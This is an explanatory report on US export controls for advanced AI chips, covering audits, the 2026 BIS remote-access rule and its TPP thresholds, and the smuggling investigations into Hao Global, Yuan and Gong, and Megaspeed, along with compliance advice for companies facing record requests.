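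Buyers have some fair objections to strict audits. A data center that lets a stranger run software on its machines may expose its customers' data, and testing interrupts paid work. An auditor can reduce the disruption by testing servers during maintenance, after the operator has removed customer data. The cost is easier to justify for large orders. Spending $500,000 to audit $630 million of servers would add less than 0.1% to the price, but sending someone to Thailand to look at one server makes little sense when its owner could email a signed response. The seller would have to accept that the response doesn't prove where the server is.

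Timing may matter as much as the quality of the test. The audit took place about three months after $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China in three weeks. A seller could limit diversion by releasing each large batch only after testing the previous one. Honest buyers would dislike the delay, but a diverter could divert only one batch before failing a test. Suppliers seem to be moving towards stricter checks. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, described Nvidia as under pressure to do more after the Super Micro investigations.

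### What an audit does for a claim not to have known

A well-designed audit can protect a seller even if the buyer deceives it. If an independent auditor had chosen 30 servers at random, tested them and found the right chips, BIS would find it hard to argue that the seller was aware of a high probability of diversion at that point. The evidence gets weaker with time, and a new red flag can outweigh it. The audit also doesn't protect the seller from a strict-liability charge if the chips were bound for China from the start.

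A poor audit can leave the seller worse off than no audit. If a manager accepts a report knowing that the auditor stayed at the buyer's expense and that a broker took the photographs, BIS could call that conscious disregard of known facts. If the manager chose a friendly auditor so that nobody would find out, that would look like willful avoidance, and a criminal court could treat it as willful blindness. The 2,107 figure, however precise, would then be evidence against the seller.

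Super Micro's position also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The compliance staff can say that the defendants lied to them. But Liaw sat on the board, and a company is generally responsible for what its employees do as part of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The alleged scheme brought Super Micro about $2.5 billion in sales, so the company would struggle to argue that Liaw and Chang acted only against its interests. Prosecutors haven't charged the company, and no court has ruled on what it knew.

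An audit can give a seller knowledge it would rather not have. A seller that finds replicas in the warehouse knows that the real servers are gone, and if they went to China without a license, General Prohibition Ten applies to any further dealings with those servers. But a seller that cancels an audit because it fears the result gives BIS evidence that it suspected diversion.

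## Checking who uses a data center's computing power

A server can pass every test in a post-delivery audit while it runs work for a company in China. The company can open an account with a data center in Japan, for example, send its code and data over the internet, and download the results without moving any chips. An AI model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, takes up about 700 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry to Shenzhen in about an hour and a half.

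Chinese companies have rented access to advanced chips for years. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2019, rented time on Nvidia's A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips.

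### Renting before November 2026

For most of this period BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing power doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. Many companies therefore believed that a data center in Malaysia could rent its H100s to a Chinese company.

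The main exception concerned weapons and military intelligence. BIS's policy statement of May 13, 2025 dealt with chips for companies that rent out computing power, wherever those companies are. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, if such a company was going to train AI models for a business headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, this was a red flag to the seller that a forbidden weapons or military-intelligence use was possible. The seller then had to inquire, and needed a license if it knew that the model would serve such a use. Crowell & Moring note that the statement also covered Americans who supported the training.

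A seller could rarely know whether a model would later be put to military use. A company may train a general language model to answer customers' questions, and an army may adopt it two years later. If the seller asked about the purpose and got a believable commercial answer, it had probably resolved the red flag.

BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China already covered a Chinese company that was the main remote user of a data center. The example in BIS's 2023 text gives that reading little support, because it describes a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider that operates outside China and would have the chips itself. A Japanese provider with Chinese customers is different, and anyone who read the example alongside the 2009 opinion could reasonably have thought that such a provider was not violating export controls.

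Congress also seemed to think there was a gap in BIS's authority. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign access to controlled items through the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill still needed the Senate's approval. BIS had supported it, apparently because it believed it lacked this power, according to WilmerHale. In November, BIS issued its own rule without waiting for the bill.

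### What triggers the license requirement

The new section 744.24 regulates the renting of computing power by restricting chip shipments to data centers. A seller needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if the seller has knowledge, at the time of the sale, that the center supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power "to or for" companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

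The 12 million figure measures what the data center provides to those customers, not the size of the order. A seller that knows a data center is already above the threshold needs a license to send it even a single server. A seller shipping 500 servers to a center without any such customers doesn't need a license under this section, though it may need one for another reason, such as shipping to Malaysia.

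The control applies to data centers in any foreign country, even a close US ally. It doesn't apply to data centers in the United States, according to National Law Review, because the chips in them haven't been exported. A Chinese company can still rent H100s in Virginia without triggering the control.

BIS allows no license exceptions and reviews applications case by case. A foreign server maker also can't rely on the usual *de minimis* rule, which exempts many foreign products from the EAR if they contain only a small share of American parts.

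### Twelve million TPP in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without passing the threshold of 12,000,000. National Law Review calculated the chip figures, which the table converts into servers with eight chips each.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
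| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 |

Because the threshold is fixed, each generation of chips reaches it with fewer machines. Nvidia also sells the B300 in racks of 72, and four of those racks exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold, though that allowance applied to purchases and the new threshold is based on access.

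Computing power below the threshold is still useful. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s but slower connections between chips. That training would take about five months on 757 H800s. The threshold would be a much greater obstacle to a company trying to match today's largest models, which need many times more computing power.

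The text measures access to computing capacity and doesn't clearly account for how long that access lasts. So a Chinese company that rents 758 H100s for a weekend would cross the threshold, while one that rents 757 for three years would not. It is also unclear how a provider should count chips that it rents by the hour to dozens of customers in turn.

### Linked sites, intermediaries and later customers

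A provider has to add up the computing power at "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they operate as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster. The link can be purely digital, so if a provider moves jobs from Tokyo to Osaka whenever Tokyo is busy, the two sites probably count as one. A large cloud company may have to count sites on several continents together.

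The words "to or for" extend the control to intermediaries. For example, a Singapore company with Singaporean owners might rent the chips to train a model for a client in Beijing. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the rule covers access used to train or supply models for restricted companies. A check on the Singapore company's owners would find nothing wrong, so the data center also has to ask whom the work is for.

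A data center's customers can change after the sale. Because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, starting to provide more than the threshold amount of computing power to Chinese companies requires a license, even though the chips have not moved. The data center or whoever else makes the change must get the license, even a company that had no part in the original sale.

Many foreign operators won't know this, which is why section 744.24(e) requires a seller that ships without a license to notify them of it. According to National Law Review, the seller must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's Know Your Customer guidance. The notice can later be evidence against the recipient, because an operator that received one and then filled its data center with Chinese customers would have trouble persuading a jury that it didn't know it needed a license.

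### Records of customers, and refusals

A seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data center's checks on its customers, according to a note to the rule quoted by National Law Review. Those checks must cover whether people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any customer.

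This is broader than the license test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppose a Chinese group spins off its Singapore cloud business to the group's shareholders. The new company may no longer have a Chinese parent, but the ownership records would still show who controls it. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A Chinese shareholder doesn't automatically mean the sale needs a license, but the seller should find out how much control that shareholder has.

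A data center may refuse to give this information because its contracts or local privacy law forbid it to name customers. The refusal is still a red flag that the seller has to resolve before shipping. An independent auditor could read the customer list and report only the amount of TPP that restricted companies use. The note calls for information about the data center's checks, so a report without names might be enough, but sellers should ask BIS before relying on one.

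The company that controls the customer accounts is the right one to ask. If a cloud company owns the servers but rents the floor space, the building's owner can confirm the lease and the electricity supply but probably doesn't know who logs in.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

Chinese shopping and social media companies also rent chips to choose which products or videos to show their users. BIS decided that these commercial recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security, so the license requirement doesn't apply to them. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes recommender systems as those that suggest products, services or content based on things like past purchases and search history.

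The exclusion applies only to access used exclusively for such a system. It doesn't extend to systems that incorporate generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Anyone relying on the exclusion has to file a report with BIS, which has published instructions and warns that they may change.

It is hard to check that a customer keeps to its stated use, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. A provider that doesn't inspect its customers' programs can still look at how they use the machines. Demand for recommendations usually rises and falls with the number of people online, while training a large model tends to keep hundreds of chips busy together for weeks. Such a pattern alone doesn't prove that a customer is training a model, but it would justify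 asking the customer about it.

### Two linked sites and three customers

Suppose a Japanese provider has 100 H100 servers in Tokyo and 40 B300 servers in Osaka, and moves work between the two cities. It has three customers.

| Customer | Servers rented | TPP | Counts toward the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese carmaker | 40 in Tokyo, 27 in Osaka | 16.7 million | No |
| Chinese game company | 60 in Tokyo | 7.6 million | Yes |
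| Singapore company with local owners, training a model for a client in Beijing | 13 in Osaka | 5.6 million | Yes, because the work is for a Chinese company |

The restricted total is 13.2 million, above the threshold. Each site would be below it if the sites were not linked. The provider would also think it was below the threshold if it accepted the Singapore company's ownership documents and asked nothing else. Since each B300 server has a TPP of 432,000, taking back three of the Singapore company's 13 servers would reduce the total to 11.9 million.

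This calculation adds the two customers' computing power together, which fits BIS's summary of the rule, since the summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies". Katten describes the threshold as applying to access for "a" restricted company. If that is right, neither customer exceeds the threshold. Adding them together is the safer choice for a provider until BIS says otherwise.

The older 2023 control, which BIS reads as having a 50% limit, may also apply. The game company uses 60% of the computing power at the Tokyo site but only 25% of the total across both sites, so the result could depend on whether BIS looks at Tokyo alone.

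Half of a data center's computing power equals the new threshold of 12 million TPP when the whole center has 24 million TPP, the equivalent of about 190 H100 servers. In smaller centers, a single Chinese customer would reach the 50% limit first, and in larger ones it would reach the new threshold first. In November 2026, Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. A 10-megawatt data center has about 97 million TPP, on the assumptions used earlier for H200 servers. If it rented 49% of that to Chinese companies, it would comply with Nvidia's instruction but provide about four times the new threshold.

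### Hidden customers and divided demand

Customers that rent through a reseller are the hardest to identify. The provider's contract and invoices show only the reseller's name, and the reseller may have sold the time to another reseller. The provider can require resellers to name the final users and check their answers against the payments, the technical contacts and the size of the account. For example, if a three-person consultancy rents 400 chips around the clock, someone else is probably using them.

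Login locations don't reliably show who a customer is. An employee of an American company may log in from Shanghai, and a Chinese company may have its engineers in Tokyo. Users can also disguise their location with software. An unexpected login from China is a reason to ask about the customer, but the absence of such logins is weak evidence that the customer isn't Chinese.

The threshold also applies separately to each provider's linked sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers and stay below the threshold at each one, though its total of 2,800 would exceed the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. The providers cannot see one another's accounts. BIS might notice the same customer in several providers' records, but only if it collected and compared them.

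Dividing the chips this way makes them worse for training one large model. Chips training a single model exchange data constantly, and connections between distant buildings are much slower than those inside one. Four groups of 700 chips are nearly as good as 2,800 chips together for running a finished model for millions of users, because each user's request can go to any group. The threshold therefore limits training more than it limits running finished models.

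BIS could lower the threshold or count a customer's computing power across all providers. A lower threshold would cover many more small rentals, while a count across providers would require providers to report their customers to a common register. Either change would make it less useful for a customer to divide its demand among providers, but would place a greater burden on the honest majority.

### Costs and early objections

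Even under the present rule, a provider with no Chinese customers must be able to show that it has none. A large cloud company can give this work to an existing compliance department, but a small provider in Norway may have to set one up before its supplier will ship. Katten warns that the rule also affects those who finance data centers. A lender that counted on rent from a Chinese tenant now has to consider whether BIS will license the service.

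Lawyers' early objections concern both the details and BIS's powers. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites are important subjects for industry comments. It also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. This could keep an honest operator's sites from being counted together, but it would also make the linked-site test less effective.

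WilmerHale questions whether BIS can require a license for renting out computing power. BIS has a good argument when a seller ships chips, because that is an export or a reexport. Its argument is weaker when a data center keeps serving a customer it had before the rule, since nothing has moved and the use has not changed. A company that challenged the rule would still have to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, which FedEx failed to do in its own challenge.

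The rule still applies to those existing services. A data center that was already providing more than the threshold amount must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, or "face future export restrictions". For a company that needs new Nvidia chips every year or two, losing its supply could be worse than a fine.

Companies have until January 19 to comment, so BIS may not have answered their objections before the window closes. The usual limit for a license decision is also 90 days, not counting pauses, so an operator that applied on December 5 could still be waiting in March, after the date it needed the license.

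## How investigators build a diversion case

A seller can refuse a customer over an unresolved doubt, but investigators have to prove what happened, often after the chips have left the country. In a criminal case, they also have to prove what each defendant knew. Most cases start from one odd record or one person who talks, and agents work backwards from there.

### Where cases start

US agencies can search export declarations without asking permission. An exporter or its freight forwarder must file one electronically for any shipment that needs a license or is worth $2,500 or more. A declaration shows only what the filer told the government, so agents look for details that don't fit. In the ALX Solutions case, a $28.4 million shipment was listed as going to a company in Singapore that US officials could not locate, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*.

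Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. In 2023 the Treasury and BIS asked them to mark reports of suspected export evasion with a common keyword so agents could find them. A report is only a lead, and investigators still need the account records for trial.

Other cases start with a tip from a warehouse worker or a competitor, or with a company that discloses its own violation, as Bosch did. Suppliers' sales records can also connect cases. If agents find a server in the wrong place, they can trace its serial number to the first buyer and then check that buyer's other orders.

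Once a case is open, BIS can subpoena business records without a judge's approval, detain a shipment, and ask a foreign government to help it visit a buyer. Searching an office or a phone normally requires a warrant, which a judge can issue only after finding probable cause. Prosecutors can also use a grand jury to demand documents and testimony.

### Hao Global's two orders

Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston investigation that prosecutors announced on December 8, 2025, used most of these tools. It produced a guilty plea and two long sworn statements by BIS agents.

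Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others knowingly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said agents had kept about $100 million of that from going overseas, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

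Ganjei described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

The Wire China describes two orders from the computer maker Lenovo, the first in October 2024, when Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. Hsu said they were for an American end user, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Hsu flew to North Carolina to inspect the goods on November 12, and the shipping papers described them only as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The goods left for Singapore on November 25 and went on to Hong Kong.

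In the second order, the bank records alone are nearly enough to show what happened. On January 15, 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards priced at $55.6 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents stopped the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta on February 24.

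The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part. Lenovo called the business "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had lied about its identity and paperwork. That description fits the first order better than the second, because Hsu had named a foreign end user for the second. Lenovo could have contacted the Thai company and asked where the 2,400 chips would run, although exports to Thailand did not require a license at the time.

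### The New Jersey warehouse

After the Atlanta stop, Hsu's chips went through warehouses around New York, and the agents' statements describe what happened there. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, sets out the case against Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia data center services company with a parent company in Beijing. O'Neill (2025), in a separate *Criminal Complaint*, sets out the case against Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a technology company in Brooklyn. A complaint requires only probable cause, so everything about Yuan and Gong in this part of the case is an allegation.

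The company that operated the warehouses received delivery orders listing the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not their contents. On May 10, 2025, its representative told agents that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey, that 26 more were coming, and that two "engineers" would inspect them on May 12. The representative had also photographed earlier inspections of goods marked "Nvidia".

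On May 12 a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse. The agent watched the two men cover Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN". Agents could find no real company by that name. One of the men said the relabeling was for "export purposes" and then said they should not discuss the export problems. The next day BIS removed more than $30 million worth of chips and servers.

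Agents could search export filings for the wording on the false labels. The outer boxes were labeled "Adapter Group", and a New York shipping company had used that phrase and similar ones in its filings since March 12. In those filings, the shipping company declared that no license was required, left the classification code blank, and gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. The Colorado address of the company named as the American seller was a co-working space, and nobody there had heard of the seller.

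Agents also found papers for 23 "Sandkyan" items whose declared recipient was the Hong Kong logistics company. Because the descriptions matched, they concluded that these were Nvidia chips already exported illegally. The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the contents of the boxes agents opened in New Jersey.

### A million dollars for the return of the chips

The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them. On May 20 the agent contacted one of them, who offered $1 million for the chips' return but wanted them inspected first. Who proposed the payment matters because a defendant can plead entrapment if the government induced an otherwise unwilling person to commit a crime. According to the agents, the conspirators proposed it themselves and asked for a fake invoice to explain it.

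Yuan allegedly recruited the inspectors. A member of the group chat asked Yuan to make sure the inspectors didn't mention China or where the goods were going, and Yuan replied, "Alright." On May 27, six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for Yuan's company, opened the boxes while undercover agents watched. The inspectors carried photographs of the relabeled boards and an inventory that listed them as Nvidia H200s, which made it hard to claim later that anyone had mistaken the boards for adapters. The $1 million then arrived in a Houston bank account that the government had set up.

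Three trucks came for the chips the next morning, and BIS openly detained the goods. Someone in the chat wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone." Fox quotes the message along with weeks of conversation before and after it, so agents obtained much of the conversation despite any deletions.

Yuan is accused of joining the conspiracy on about May 21, eight days after the government had taken the chips. *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003) concerned two men who came to collect a truckload of drugs that police had already seized. The Supreme Court held that a conspiracy doesn't end just because the government has secretly made it impossible to carry out. Prosecutors still have to prove that Yuan agreed to an illegal export, not only to recover a friendly company's property.

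An employee of Yuan's company was also helping the agents, and reported on May 28 that Nvidia chips were being kept in the company's office in Sterling, Virginia. The employee later gave agents the labels that had been removed from the chips. The chips went to a New Jersey warehouse whose staff said they handled only imports. The papers first listed a buyer in Germany, at a company that one of the conspirators had registered through the German consulate in China, and then a buyer in Taiwan. When agents opened the 26 boxes in June, they found 85 A100s worth about $663,000.

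### What each kind of evidence shows

Prosecutors need to connect a particular person to the chips' destination and, for the charge against Yuan, show that Yuan knew the export was unlawful. The same evidence can be strong against one person and nearly worthless against another.

| Evidence | Knowledge that the chips were going to China | Knowledge that this was unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Hong Kong or China | Good evidence against whoever controlled the account | Little, because a Chinese company may pay for many lawful things |
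| False description in an export filing | Little, unless other papers show the destination | Strong against the person who invented it, weak against a forwarder who copied it |
| False labels | Little by themselves | Strong against whoever ordered them, weaker against a hired worker |
| Instructions not to mention China | Strong | Fairly strong, since a lawful shipment would rarely need them |
| A false story told after a seizure | Depends on the story | Strong about that moment, less so about earlier months |

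Hsu's case was the easiest to prove because Hsu had told Lenovo about end users that did not exist or were not getting the chips, while taking money from the real buyers.

The agents' evidence against Gong includes a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses", in which Gong told workers when and where to go. A worker said that Gong paid for four or five relabeling jobs. O'Neill also says that Gong was in a chat named after the Hong Kong logistics company and its "label changing service". This is good evidence that Gong organized the concealment. But none of Gong's messages that O'Neill quotes mentions China or a license, and the worker said that Gong never explained the purpose of the relabeling, so a jury would have to infer it.

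The evidence against Yuan includes messages that can be read two ways. After the seizure, colleagues circulated a document on how to answer BIS. It described the supposed seller as "actually a shell company" and discussed building a website for it. Yuan warned in a voice note that manipulating the papers would be "quite obvious". Prosecutors can argue that Yuan was worried about getting caught, while Yuan's lawyers can argue that Yuan was a manager advising against a bad idea, and can point to an earlier message in which Yuan wanted a response "based on the facts". Similarly, Yuan allegedly had Nvidia's labels taken off the Virginia chips but refused to let the employee put false ones on. According to the employee, Yuan thought the false labels would look suspicious.

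### The order for White House records

Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, and the defense argued that internal records of the president's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their innocence.

In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026), Hoyt treated the president and the Justice Department as a single prosecuting arm of government, and had indicated that refusing to comply would justify dismissing the case. The Justice Department claimed the records were privileged. Hoyt reversed the order on June 15, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records*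 (2026).

The dispute was about what prosecutors had to disclose before trial and did not keep any evidence from the jury. The records would probably have been of little use to a jury in judging willfulness, because Gong and Yuan could not have relied in May 2025 on private discussions they had never seen. The public change of policy may help them more. Jurors may struggle to see the chips as a grave danger after the president approved their sale, even though a license was required at the time and nobody in the case had one.

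Hoyt also postponed the June 15 trial without setting a new date. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and Gong up to 10, and both are presumed innocent. Hsu, who remained free on bond after the plea, also faced up to 10 years, with sentencing scheduled for February 18, 2026.

### Megaspeed

Agents made a $30 million seizure within three days of the warehouse tip. The government's inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has lasted about two years without a charge.

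The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Megaspeed had begun importing billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia and was developing data centers for Chinese clients, including Alibaba, IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* reported. Serving those clients was not necessarily illegal then, so agents had to find out whether the equipment had gone to China or whether Megaspeed had bought it for a Chinese company.

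In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The handover is in dispute. IBTimes UK, relaying the New York Times, reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS investigators in August 2025 to ask for a meeting and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, had allowed the contact. The agents declined, and some feared that the contact could compromise the inquiry because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject. Commerce then paused its work at the Justice Department's request. The New York Times did not establish that Nvidia had improperly caused the pause, and Nvidia said it had contacted officials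 to provide information and seek guidance.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that several departments had backed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months", according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). By then the case was a scandal, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had reportedly had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect her of spying for China, an allegation China calls groundless. House members interviewed Jensen Huang behind closed doors for 12 hours on December 1, according to Viviani's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's marathon House interview leaves lawmakers unconvinced* (2026).

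BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on November 23. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain "why this took so long". Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

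BIS can list a company if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company poses a risk to US interests. It doesn't have to show knowledge, so a listing is much quicker than a prosecution, and Megaspeed's listing is not a finding that it broke the law. An agency may delay a listing so that a suspect doesn't learn of an investigation, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025 at the latest. Prosecutors could have had other reasons to wait that they haven't made public, such as protecting witnesses.

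Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, criticized Megaspeed's Entity List entry for leaving out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends an entry to many foreign-made products that depend on US technology. He argued that without it the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's processors, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under the EAR wherever they are made.

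Tom's Hardware makes the stronger argument about the most important chips. Megaspeed already needed a license for them in Singapore and Malaysia under the November rule, and the listing replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial. But McGuire's criticism holds for foreign-made chips below the performance thresholds, which Megaspeed may still be able to buy.

### BIS's people and money

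Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about $191 million for fiscal 2024 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026, to cover writing rules and deciding licenses as well as enforcement. The servers that allegedly reached China during three weeks of the Super Micro scheme were worth more than twice the bureau's 2026 budget.

The Wire China reports a steady loss of BIS employees since early 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that the administration had forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technology. Experienced agents are hard to replace. In New Jersey, BIS needed someone who could talk to the workers in Mandarin and others who could trace a shipping label through thousands of customs filings.

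Visits to foreign buyers are harder to increase than searches of American data, because each visit requires an officer's time and the host government's help. Buyers can also try to deceive the officer, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case.

Tips cost BIS much less. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that someone had reported the Gatekeeper shipments "out of the goodness of their heart". A bipartisan bill would let BIS pay people who report violations. If, for example, the reward were 10% of the penalty, a tip that led to a penalty the size of Applied Materials' would earn about $25 million. A reward that large would be enough to compete with what a smuggler could pay for silence, but it would also bring BIS more bad tips to sort through.

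### When a request for records arrives

A company should first find out what kind of request it has received. Agents may be making a voluntary outreach visit or serving an administrative subpoena, and each creates different duties. A grand jury subpoena means that a criminal investigation is under way, though the recipient may be only a witness. Agents with a search warrant don't need the company's consent, and staff must not obstruct them. In every case, the company should call an export control lawyer before answering questions about the facts.

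A company contacted by investigators should preserve its records the same day, including by turning off automatic deletion and keeping work messages on employees' own phones. The EAR forbid a company to destroy a record that BIS has requested, even informally, unless BIS agrees in writing. This applies even after the usual five-year retention period has ended. Telling colleagues to delete a chat can give prosecutors a strong obstruction case even when the export case is weak.

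The company should hand over documents as they are. If the file has no end-user certificate, it should say so. Asking the customer for one now and backdating it would be a new offense, because false statements to BIS violate the EAR even if the original sale was legal. A written explanation is fine if it carries the date it was written. By contrast, Yuan's colleagues allegedly chose a chain of buyers first and then listed the contracts and invoices they would need to support it.

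Employees should know that they may speak to agents or decline, and that they may have their own lawyer. Managers shouldn't suggest answers. If the company wants to contact investigators, its lawyer should approach the agents or prosecutors handling the case. The alarm over Teter's email shows that an offer to help can easily look like pressure when it mentions the agents' boss.

An investigator's request for records about a customer is itself information about that customer. A seller that receives one should hold the customer's pending orders, repairs and software updates until it has reviewed the account, because General Prohibition Ten may apply. It also shouldn't warn the customer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the request for its records, and a supplier that kept shipping after such a request would need a very good explanation.

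The review may uncover a violation that BIS hasn't mentioned. A company normally gets the reduced penalty for self-reporting only if BIS receives its disclosure before the government has learned substantially the same facts from another source and begun an inquiry. The company has probably lost that chance for the sales named in the request, though cooperating can lower the penalty. It may still have time to report sales to other customers.

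## What a company's claim of full compliance does and does not show

A company whose chips investigators are tracing has to answer its customers, its investors and sometimes Congress long before the investigation ends. It often answers in one sentence, such as "we comply fully with all export control laws". Executives use such statements to make at least four different claims: that the company broke no rule, that it did not knowingly sell to a restricted user, that it knows of no diversion, and that it checked and can report what it found.

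### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does it settle whether staff were aware of a high probability of diversion? |
|---|---|---|
| "We broke no rule" | Every sale, repair and software download, with the license or the reason none was necessary; what the staff involved knew; a correct reading of the law | Yes, if it is true, but an outsider can rarely confirm it |
| "We did not knowingly sell to a restricted user" | The messages and files of everyone who dealt with the buyer, and the meaning of "knowingly" | Only if "knowingly" has its EAR meaning |
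| "We know of no diversion" | A description of where the company looked, including tips, press reports and questions from investigators | No, because a company can have strong suspicions and no confirmed case |
| "We checked, and here is what we found" | Dates, method, the list of machines, the results, and what the inspectors couldn't see | Partly. Good results lower the probability, and a blocked inspection may raise it |

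A company's claim that it broke no rule depends on its reading of the law as well as on the facts. Applied Materials could have made that claim sincerely in 2021, because it thought that finishing its machines in Korea took them outside the EAR, but it later paid $252 million. An executive who makes the claim can also be wrong because of what employees in another office knew. Cadence's sales staff in China knew who their customer was about five years before the company's American lawyers found out.

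Under the EAR, a seller who was aware of an 80% chance of diversion would have great difficulty denying knowledge, even though people don't ordinarily say they "know" something they think is 80% likely. The words "sell to" in a company's claim may also cover only sales to the company on the invoice. Super Micro's independent directors, for example, ruled out only *direct* sales to *known* restricted parties.

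A company that has never looked for diversion can truthfully say it knows of none. "There is no evidence of diversion" is a much stronger claim because it covers everyone's evidence, not only the company's. A single customs seizure or indictment is enough to make that claim false, since either is evidence of diversion, though not proof.

### What Nvidia said before December 2026

On May 17, 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports that he cited the weight of Nvidia's biggest systems, nearly two tons, and said that customers "monitor themselves very carefully" because they want to keep buying. Neither reason came from an inspection, and freight forwarders can ship systems that heavy. Singapore had charged three men in February with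 lying to suppliers about who would use AI servers, and BIS had published its guidance on preventing diversion four days before the interview.

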